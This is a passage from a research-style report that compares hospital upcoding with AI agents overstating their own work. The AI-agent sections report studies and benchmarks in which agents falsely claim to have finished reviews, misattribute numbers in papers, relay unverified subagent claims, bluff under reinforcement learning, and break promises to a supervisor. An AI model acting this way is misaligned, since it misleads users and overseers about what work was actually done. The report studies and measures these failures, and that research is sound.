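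Another complaint is about downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. The American Hospital Association says that some insurers do this automatically, without looking at the patient's documentation, and often reverse the decision on appeal. If so, these insurers' software has the opposite fault to the one they see in hospitals' tools, because it would reduce payment for accurate claims as well as inaccurate ones. Chalker replied that a qualified clinician always reviews clinical denials at Blue Cross companies. That does not fully answer the complaint, because a downcoded claim is partly paid rather than denied.

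Bot Mutiny quotes Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, who fears an "administrative arms race" in which both sides buy expensive software that does nothing for patients. PHTI cites estimates that administrative waste in American health care already costs $350 billion a year, with $266 billion of that from administrative complexity and most or all of the rest from fraud and abuse.

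AI billing is still a fairly small part of the rise in medical costs. Fortune (2026) described a report that ranked it first among new cost pressures, but one of its writers said labour and supplies accounted for more of the increase.

### How much was extra work, fuller recording or overstatement

No study measured this split directly, but the published figures allow some rough estimates.

| Result | Extra work | Change in recording |
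|---|---|---|
| UCSF: 5.8% more billing units | About half | About half, if visits were no more complex |
| Rotenstein and colleagues: $167 more a month | Possibly all of it | Little or none visible |
| Aslim and colleagues: about 20% more billing units | Some, from additional visits | Unknown |
| Wennberg and colleagues: anaemia at the audited system, 2.9% to 23.5% | Not applicable | At least three quarters overstatement, by the insurer's criteria |
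| Wennberg and colleagues: anaemia at fast-growing hospitals, 4.0% to 12.3% | Little, judging by transfusions | Most of the rise, but the split is unknown |

At UCSF, visits rose by 2.8% and billing units by 5.8%, so units per visit rose by about 2.9%. The rise in units per visit could come from fuller notes, overstated notes or patients with more complex problems. If it came entirely from changes in how visits were recorded, it would be slightly larger than the increase in hospital payments from DRG creep in a typical year after a major rule change.

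The five-centre study found 0.49 more visits a week, or about 2.1 a month. Dividing the additional monthly revenue of $167 by 2.1 gives $79 per additional visit. Even at pre-2021 prices, a level 3 visit paid about $73 and a level 4 visit about $108. The additional visits could therefore account for all of the additional revenue, so there is no sign that clinicians billed their other visits at higher levels. This is only a rough check, because the revenue estimate has a margin of error of about $81 and some appointments don't carry one of these visit codes.

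The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because billing units can come from any service a physician provides, whereas Rotenstein and colleagues priced only visits. Still, the larger study gives little evidence that scribes have sharply raised visit levels, at least in academic centres during the first months of use.

The Abridge study is harder to interpret. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month, and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. If about half of all appointments were already at those levels, five or six more with the same mix would add about three high-level visits, so the increase is not enough to show a shift towards more complex visits.

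The audit allows a firmer calculation for hospital stays, though only for one hospital system. In 2024, the system recorded 23.5 anaemia diagnoses per 100 maternity stays. If fewer than 20% of those were valid, at least 18.8 were invalid. In 2022 it recorded 2.9 per 100 stays, so even if all of those were invalid, invalid diagnoses rose by at least 15.9 per 100 stays, or 77% of the total rise of 20.6. This estimate assumes that the audited cases were typical of the system's anaemia diagnoses and that the insurer's criteria were reasonable.

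Elsewhere, the balance between fuller recording and overstatement is unknown. Whaley thinks many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, but others make no difference to the patient's care. An audit of ordinary hospitals could test this if hospitals and insurers agreed on the criteria beforehand. Nobody has published the chart reviews needed to divide the $942 million in the September analysis between fuller recording and overstatement.

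## How accurately AI agents report their own work

Researchers can check an AI agent's report of its own work against the execution log. Most of this research concerns coding agents, partly because many developers have published logs of their sessions with these agents.

### Five file reviews

The most controlled test is OverclaimBench, the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues. An agent receives a folder of files and a neutral request to review them, write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off.

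| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Work plan drawn from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Lack of room can't explain why the proprietary models skipped files, because even the largest folder would fill only 76% of their smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

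Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding software, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. A program worked out which files each agent had touched, generously counting a file on the evidence of a single line found in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. This judge could make mistakes, but when the researchers had it judge every incomplete review eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases.

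The agent left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in another 213, and admitted that it hadn't covered everything in the remaining 152. Its reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had touched only 136 of them. Agents sometimes report partial work accurately. Claude Opus 5 once wrote that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it hadn't read.

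| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete reviews that were misleading | Incomplete reviews with a false claim of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% | 55% |
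| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 56% |

Grok-4.6 usually left the gap out of its report, so counting only false claims would make it look by far the most honest. Opus 5 has the lowest misleading rate, but whenever it didn't admit a gap, it claimed to have covered everything. Small differences between models don't mean much, because each percentage in the last two columns comes from 40 to 82 reviews of the same few folders.

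Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The difference came from whether the agent had read the relevant lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of the admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But users who know that 113 proofs are unread know where to look next, and they would have no reason to look if they believed the review was complete.

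An execution log can't expose every false claim an agent makes about its work. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only a defective proof, in some runs the model approved it and claimed to have checked it line by line. Its reports in those runs gave the correct version of the faulty step, as if the model had recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file. The log would show only that the model had opened the proof.

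### Handing work to subagents

Some agents can pass parts of a task to subagents, which are separate instances of a model that report their findings back. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks, forbidding subagents in 600 runs and requiring them in another 600.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
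| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

With subagents, a user would have received fewer misleading reports (183 instead of 276), because many more of the reviews were complete. The paper concludes that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty, which is true of the reviews that stayed incomplete.

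The misleading rate may be higher because the main agent doesn't check its subagents' findings. In a document that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

All these rates come from long, tedious reviews. The researchers chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. OverclaimBench therefore can't show how often everyday work reports are wrong.

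### Reports from real projects

Yang and colleagues drew 435 work reports from random sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They checked the claims in each report against the record of the work up to that point. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or that went beyond it, in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The researchers also measured an automated checker's error rates against their own labels. Those rates imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in 409 reports were unfaithful.

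For the kinds of false claim, they used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100. |
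| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as deployed and healthy, but the health check concerned an older version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category. The shares may not hold for the 435 sampled reports, because a user is more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation of an old fault. In many of these cases the agent had done real work and passed real tests, then claimed more than the tests showed. Users took 4.3 more turns on average to deal with the problem.

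False reports also seem to err in one direction, by overstating the work done. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small. Hospital coding errors were more mixed. In the federal audit of stays from 1984 and 1985, 38% of the errors did not favour the hospital.

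It is harder to say whether false reporting is becoming more common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. That percentage is a share of the episodes, not of all sessions or reports.

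Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became rarer per developer message, but the share involving false reports rose. The number of false reports per message could therefore have risen or fallen. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages while the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would drop from 20 to 15 per 1,000 messages.

Part of the rise may also come from a change in tools. False reports made up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% with agents built into code editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly later in the period. The rise was not statistically significant within either group. Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers noticed and complained about.

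The field studies are only partly independent because they share data. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 challenged claims by starting from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. All the sessions come from developers who chose to make their logs public, and these developers may not be typical.

### What the reports leave out

An agent's final message can be accurate and still leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed all 5,851 sessions in their release of SWE-chat and, in the 5,115 where it was possible, compared the agent's final message with its execution log. On average, the message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims.

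Much of this omission is ordinary summarising, because few readers want a list of 59 actions. The figure probably also exaggerates the omission, because it compares only the last message with the log of the whole session, and an agent may have described earlier work in earlier messages. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't treat a sparse report as a warning that the work has problems.

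Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports follow the work or the plan that the agent announced beforehand. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. For each report they then calculated

lean = (share of the report's steps found in the plan, in order) − (share found in the log, in order)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It skips the tests but reports all three steps. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the result is 1 − 0.67, or +0.33. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

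Across 2,327 sessions, agents' reports did not generally lean towards their plans, and the median lean was zero. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report leaned towards the plan (correlation 0.55).

Some of that correlation comes from the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The value can therefore rise above zero only when the agent departs from the plan. But departing from the plan doesn't guarantee a value above zero, and in the sessions where agents departed furthest, reports did tend to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. This is reasonable evidence that reports are biased towards the plan, but the correlation makes the effect look stronger than it is.

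### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents can now run experiments and write complete research papers about them. In the Into the Unknown benchmark, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity checks. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined why the other 114 failed.

The judge rarely found outright cheating. Only 1% of its checks for hard-coded results failed, compared with 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the code. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded only 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

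The researchers then traced 211 reported results back to the agents' files and found support for 158. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files as a different quantity, and six did not appear at all. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as its method's error, and another presented the result of a single run as the average of three. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

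Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers are real but misattributed. This conclusion needs caution because the agents' files contain so many numbers. When the researchers altered reported values slightly to make them certainly wrong, about 88% still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something by coincidence, and the labelling rules would count it as misattributed. In one case, a quantum computing result of 1.57 was matched to a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Only a few matches were that unrelated, so misattribution is probably common, but 81% is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

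About a quarter of the 211 results lacked support. The true rate for these agents is probably somewhat higher, because the sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace.

### What developers disclose about their own models

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what problems they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task was completed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour seen in coding work.

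Anthropic also tests whether a model discloses failures when it summarises coding work. The model receives a transcript containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as a failed test or a missing feature. Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) by the technology company Digital Applied.

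In OverclaimBench, by contrast, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40% of all its runs. The results may differ because a model can be good at disclosing visible failures and still be bad at noticing what it skipped. In Anthropic's test, the failures are in the transcript that the model has just read. In OverclaimBench, the model has to keep track of what it did not do, and a file it never opened produces no error message.

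*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same card, describes six other recurring problems that Anthropic documented in real use, from 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5. For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Two other system cards raise concerns about honesty beyond work reports. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false. A company that sells a model has a reason to describe it favorably in its system card, though these admissions are unflattering.

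### Why these figures can't be compared with those for billing

The 37% of work reports with an unfaithful claim is a gap at one time and could be the same every year. It isn't comparable to the hospital figure, which measures drift as the share of growth in hospital severity that came from coding (up to two thirds in one study). The trend Tang and colleagues found comes closest to a measure of growth, but it shows a change in the mix of complaints, not in how often reports are false.

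The 37% figure also counts a report with one small error the same as a report that is false throughout, so it depends on how many claims each report makes. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a report with two claims contains an error about 10% of the time, and one with ten claims about 40% of the time.

The error can be much smaller than such a count suggests. In the OverclaimBench runs without subagents, 57% of reviews were incomplete, but agents touched 86.9% of the files on average. Even a reader who took every report to mean a complete review would have overestimated the share of files touched by an average of only 13 percentage points, though the share of lines read by 33. Similarly, in the federal audit of hospital stays, about a fifth of the DRGs were wrong, but payments were less than 2% too high.

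Auditors could grade each piece of an agent's work twice on the same scale, once from the agent's report alone and once from the execution log and the finished product. The average difference would show how much the reports inflate the grade, much as the Medicare audit compared what a hospital was paid with what its charts supported. Repeating this on the same tasks with a later version of the agent would show how the inflation changes between versions.

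Suppose graders who see only an AI agent's reports give its first version 80 points and its next version 90, while graders who check the work give them 76 and 82. The reported grade rose by 10 points and the true grade by 6, so 4 points of the reported gain are drift. OverclaimBench already has the fixed tasks and logs needed to measure drift this way, but its published results come from a single round of testing.

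## Does drift grow when the record is rewarded?

Hospitals and private plans earn more from fuller records, and their records have drifted in the direction that pays. AI agents tend to overstate their work. This looks like the effect of reward, but changing rules, careless work and better software could produce some of the same errors. The argument that reward itself causes drift has four premises:

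1. The reward follows the record, because the payer or grader can't see what happened.
2. Improving the record is cheaper than improving reality.
3. Checks are rare or weak.
4. The author adapts to the reward.

If any of these conditions fails, drift should be small. For instance, an author who faces a strict auditor gains little from a flattering record, however easy it is to write.

### A small model

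Suppose an author chooses an amount of real effort, *e*, and an amount of inflation, *m*, which is anything that improves the record without improving the work. The payer sees only the total and pays *w* for each unit of it. The author picks *e* and *m* to maximise

w(e + m) − e²/2 − k·m²/2 − aF·m

The first term is the reward. The squared terms are the costs of effort and inflation, which climb faster as the author does more of either, and *k* sets how costly inflation is relative to effort. In the last term, *a* is the chance of an audit and *F* is the penalty for each unit of inflation. The author adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns, and does the same with inflation, so

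e = w and m = (w − aF)/k

(If aF is larger than w, the author doesn't inflate at all.) With a reward of 1, the results look like this:

| | *k* | *aF* | Real effort | Inflation | Inflated share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly inflation, no audits | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Cheap inflation, no audits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Cheap inflation, audits | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |

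A tool that makes records easier to improve lowers *k*. When *k* falls from 4 to 1, the record grows from 1.25 to 2 while the real work stays at 1, so the whole increase is drift.

The expected penalty must equal three quarters of the reward to bring the inflated share back to 20%. The payer has to audit 75% of records if the author only has to repay the inflated amount, but auditing 15% is enough if the author must repay five times that amount. As inflating records becomes easier still, the expected penalty has to approach the full reward.

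Without audits, a higher reward increases effort and inflation in the same proportion, so the inflated share stays the same. With audits, if the expected penalty stays at 0.75 while the reward doubles from 1 to 2, the inflated share rises from 20% to 38%. To prevent that rise, a payer that increases the reward has to raise the penalty or audit more often.

In the model, the level of inflation stays constant as long as the reward, the difficulty of inflating and the audits do. Drift comes from a change in one of them, such as a new price list or a tool that makes inflating easier. This roughly fits the hospital evidence, in which drift was fastest just after Medicare changed what it paid for, although real hospitals take years to adjust.

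The model treats all inflation alike, but fuller recording carries little risk of a penalty, so it should grow more easily than overstatement. The model also assumes that the author can inflate records without working less, whereas an agent that falsely reports a finished review has usually skipped part of the work. Finally, it assumes that the payer never changes its prices or checks suspicious records more closely.

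*Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2008) presents a richer model, in which a provider can attract patients by raising quality or can inflate its reported activity, and the purchaser chooses both the price and the audit policy. The paper examines whether it matters if the purchaser can commit to its audits in advance. Without that commitment, once the threat of audits has deterred inflated reporting, the purchaser may be tempted to save the cost of carrying them out, and providers can foresee this.

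When quality and inflation add up, as in the small model, and the purchaser is free to set the price, commitment doesn't affect quality, inflation or the purchaser's net benefit. When they multiply each other, a purchaser that can't commit will audit more and get less inflation. But it will also get lower quality and end up worse off, so the policy with the least inflation isn't always the best one.

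In *Manipulation and auditing of public sector contracts* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2013), a purchaser that hasn't committed to an audit policy audits more when reported activity is high. Providers respond by reducing their activity, and both inflation and real quality fall. The small model gives the same result if the chance of an audit grows with the size of the record. With *w* and *k* at 1 and an expected penalty per unit of inflation equal to half the record, inflation falls from 1 to 0.29 and real effort falls from 1 to 0.86.

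### Whether the reward follows the record

Hospitals are rewarded for what they record, because Medicare by law pays them according to the codes on the claim. It is less clear whether AI scribes are rewarded this way, because a vendor may never train its software on revenue.

Reward can also work through selection. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, studied American hospitals from 1985 to 1996. A 1988 change in Medicare's rules gave hospitals a chance to raise their operating margins by five percentage points or more through upcoding alone. Hospitals that had left more of this money unclaimed were more likely to get new, for-profit managers, so coding could change without the old managers learning anything. Software could be selected in the same way if hospitals keep the products that raise revenue, though that is an analogy and not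 evidence about scribes.

An AI agent's record is rewarded whenever the grader relies on what the model writes about its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning against a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model uses to score each answer. During training, the model increasingly stated that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the question asked for. The second model could give such answers high scores.

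### Whether recording is cheaper than care

The same 1988 change was close to an experiment on this question. About 40% of DRGs came in pairs, and patients went into the better-paid one if they had a complication or were at least 70. Patients without complications turned out to cost about the same at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. According to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of Leemore Dafny's research, the price of the better-paid DRG in each pair rose by an average of 11%, and the other's price fell by 6%.

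In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) found that hospitals responded mainly by changing how they coded patients, which brought them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. Coding shifted more in diagnosis pairs where the price difference had widened more. Hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, and there was little sign of more intensive care except for elective diagnoses.

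This is strong evidence that prices affect records, because the new prices weren't caused by changes in patients' health. It doesn't show how many of the new codes were false. Before 1988, hospitals earned nothing for recording a complication in a patient over 70, so some probably left out real complications. According to NBER, hospitals also spent the extra money on real care, but spread it across all their patients.

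*How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) uses Medicare stays from 2005 to 2009 to study how the effort of documentation affects the codes hospitals report. When Medicare tightened its requirements for complications in late 2007, hospitals needed more specific documentation to justify the best-paid codes. Electronic records make that documentation easier. After the reform, hospitals that already had them increased their share of top codes by 2.0 percentage points relative to hospitals without them. By the same comparison, the share rose 2.67 points for medical stays but fell 1.87 points for surgical stays, perhaps because surgeons use these systems less. If every hospital had behaved like the early adopters, Medicare would have paid about $1 billion more a year.

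Reward doesn't explain all of this. Before the reform, hospitals used top codes more when the extra payment for them grew, but afterwards they did not. And when Medicare began to penalise certain preventable complications in late 2008, hospitals with electronic records reported more of them, which lost them money in the short term. Fear of a later audit may have played a part, but the simpler explanation is that easier recording makes records fuller, even where that loses money. Providers can fairly cite this in defence of AI coding tools. It also means a tool can cause drift even if nobody is trying to raise revenue.

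Claiming to have done a task can take an AI agent far less computation than doing it. For example, an agent can claim in one sentence to have read 240 mathematical proofs, when reading them would take a great deal of computation.

### Checks, law and professional duty

Naegelen and Mougeot show theoretically that if sicker patients are to receive more intensive treatment, no payment scheme can reliably deter upcoding without audits. Anthun (2021), in *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, reports that a Norwegian committee audits coding every year and cuts the funding of hospitals that misuse it, typically by less than 0.1% of their total budgets. Such small cuts could mean that hospitals rarely misuse coding or that the committee rarely detects it.

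An obvious objection is that doctors and coders are not the calculating authors of the small model. They have professional duties, and they can face prosecution for false claims. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, provide some evidence on how far this restrains them. They compared pneumonia with respiratory infections, two categories that are often hard to tell apart, although a respiratory infection paid about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive DRG rose everywhere, but by very different amounts:

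| Type of hospital | Rise in the share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Not-for-profit throughout | 10 |
| For-profit throughout | 23 |
| Converted to for-profit | 37 |

All these hospitals faced the same Medicare rules and law, so something about ownership evidently weakened the restraint. But not-for-profit hospitals in markets with many for-profit competitors upcoded almost as much as for-profit hospitals. The share dropped significantly after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity hit the industry. In the model's terms, the expected penalty rose and inflation fell. If the threat of a lawsuit was enough to change the codes, hospitals can't have been coding only what their patients had.

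Conscience also affects which records people inflate. Jürges and Köberlein found that upcoding of premature babies in Germany followed the financial incentive, but that among babies of the same weight, doctors and midwives upcoded more often when the baby was in poor health and likely to need expensive treatment. They may have found it easier to cheat when doing so brought the payment closer to the true cost.

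So duty and law reduce drift but do not eliminate it. An AI coding tool could weaken their effect, because a doctor who would never invent a diagnosis may still accept one the tool suggests. An AI agent has no licence to lose and does not face prosecution, and its honesty depends on its training.

### How hospitals and models adapt

Competition can push authors to adapt their records even when they gain nothing as a group. France divides a fixed national budget among its hospitals in proportion to the payment units each one records. Suppose two hospitals each record 100 units and split a budget of €200 million. If one raises its total to 110 by coding cases as more severe, it receives €104.8 million and the other gets €95.2 million. If both do it, each receives €100 million, as before.

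In 2009 France expanded its classification of hospital stays from about 800 groups to 2,200, with four levels of severity. Milcent (2016), in *Upcoding and heterogeneity in hospitals' response*, applied one version of the grouping software to stays from before and after the change, so differences between versions couldn't distort the result. The probability that a hospital coded a stay as non-severe fell by about 2.1%. For-profit hospitals responded most, and money moved to them from public hospitals without any change in care.

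Reinforcement learning can set up a similar competition among a model's own answers. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, including any that overstate their success.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this trains a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a computer program is correct or buggy. It can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which the program fails, but no test can prove that a program is correct. Suppose the reward pays *b* for the answer "correct", which nobody checks, and *r* for "buggy" with an input that really does expose the fault. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If a share *p* of the model's attempts to expose the fault succeed, an honest attempt pays p·r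 on average, so as a first approximation honesty should survive only if

p·r / b > 1

One of their coding models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training. For that model, training will favour bluffing unless the reward for honest work is at least 1.36 times the reward for bluffing.

The experiments mostly supported this. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether anyone checked the work. In a logic puzzle with the ratio at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker ended with the model honest 68–85% of the time. In four other runs, the honest answer earned the same reward on average, but it was given at random, whether or not the proof was valid. All four collapsed. With a real checker, getting better at the task raised the model's reward,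 until honest work earned more than bluffing. The small model doesn't include this effect because its audits only punish.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused a different error. With the ratio at 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards agents generously for admitting failures might therefore get reports of failures that never happened.

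These were small models, and the researchers had designed the rewards to encourage this behavior. Evidence from larger systems goes back to 2024, when Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people with little time to check them, without making the model better at the task.

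Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

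| | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, gave a similar result. A further experiment makes it less likely that the later version had simply absorbed the documents better. When the documents concerned harmless coding style choices, later versions more closely followed the style the grader supposedly preferred, though the increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, had much less effect.

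This supports the premise that authors adapt, at least for this model. Late in training, the model broke its promise only 9% of the time if the documents stated that honesty is rewarded, so adaptation can increase honesty as well as reduce it. Safety training might change these results, and Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released. The misleading file reviews that Smyth and colleagues collected fit the same explanation, but they come from finished models and so can't show that reward caused them.

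### Whether drift stops by itself

If 10% of patients have a condition and the record lists 4%, fuller recording can raise the figure to 10% at most. Norway seems to have reached such a limit. Anthun grouped all inpatient stays from 1999 to 2012 under one fixed set of rules and looked at those where a complication raises the payment. The share with a complication rose from 27.9% in 1999 to 44.0% in 2006, then fell to 42.5% by 2012. Anthun concludes that hospitals adapted once to a new system and did not keep drifting.

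That is a good reason not to extrapolate any early rise in AI-assisted coding. But Norwegian hospitals are mostly public, and their experience differs from America's, where the most severe hospital stays were still becoming more common in 2019 and private plans' coding intensity was still growing in 2024. American payers keep changing what they pay for, and each change gives hospitals and plans something new to record. Better tools further reduce the effort of recording. Overstatement can also go much further than fuller recording, since a record can list people who don't have the condition.

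Even where drift stops, the record stays at its new level, and a payer that keeps its old prices goes on overpaying.

An agent's report has a limit too, because it can't claim more than complete success. As agents improve, they have fewer failures to hide, but people tend to give better agents harder work.

### When other models read AI-written notes

Gowrisankaran and colleagues explain that hospital coders rely mainly on the discharge summary. A language model may now write that summary from notes that other models drafted, so an error in one note can spread to the summary and then to the codes, even when nobody is rewarded for the error.

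Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used the records of 300 hospital patients to test whether AI summaries repeat an unsupported diagnosis. They had a model add a diagnosis to one note, worded as an open possibility and found nowhere else in the record. Other models then summarised the stay. The main model repeated the planted diagnosis in 25% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

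The models nearly always kept the wording tentative, but American coding rules let a hospital report a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge as if the patient had it. Some of the planted diagnoses were reasonable. A clinician who reviewed 24 of them judged 14 to be unsupported, and half of those 14 still reached the summary. The experiment measures how errors spread once they are in the record, not how often scribes make them.

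AI-written notes can also become training data. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real clinical notes, had it write new ones, trained a fresh copy on those, and repeated the process for four generations. The number of different medical terms in one set of notes fell from 656 to 222. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from generated X-ray reports. But when a model wrote reports from actual X-ray images, it reported a collapsed lung in 34% of cases at first and 95% by the end. These errors don't all change payments in the same direction.

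The experiment is a worst case, since no hospital would train only on a model's own output. Adding real notes to the training data and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety, while generating more artificial notes did not help. To add real notes, a developer has to know which notes a person wrote, which is hard once a clinic has deleted the scribe's drafts.

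## How to detect drift and measure it

To tell whether a record has drifted, an investigator has to compare it with something else, such as blood tests, a price list or a log of an AI agent's actions, because a rising count isn't enough evidence by itself. Each of these comparisons misses some kinds of drift.

### Laboratory values, treatments and outcomes

If a hospital records more kidney failure, its patients' blood tests should show more of it too. Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, made this comparison for 191,695 stays at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. In each stay, a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign of suspected infection. For each kind of organ failure, they used one unchanged clinical marker across all nine years. The kidney marker was a large rise in creatinine, a waste product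 that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

| Per 10,000 hospital stays | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for acute kidney failure | 322 | 547 |
| Creatinine marker | 354 | 260 |
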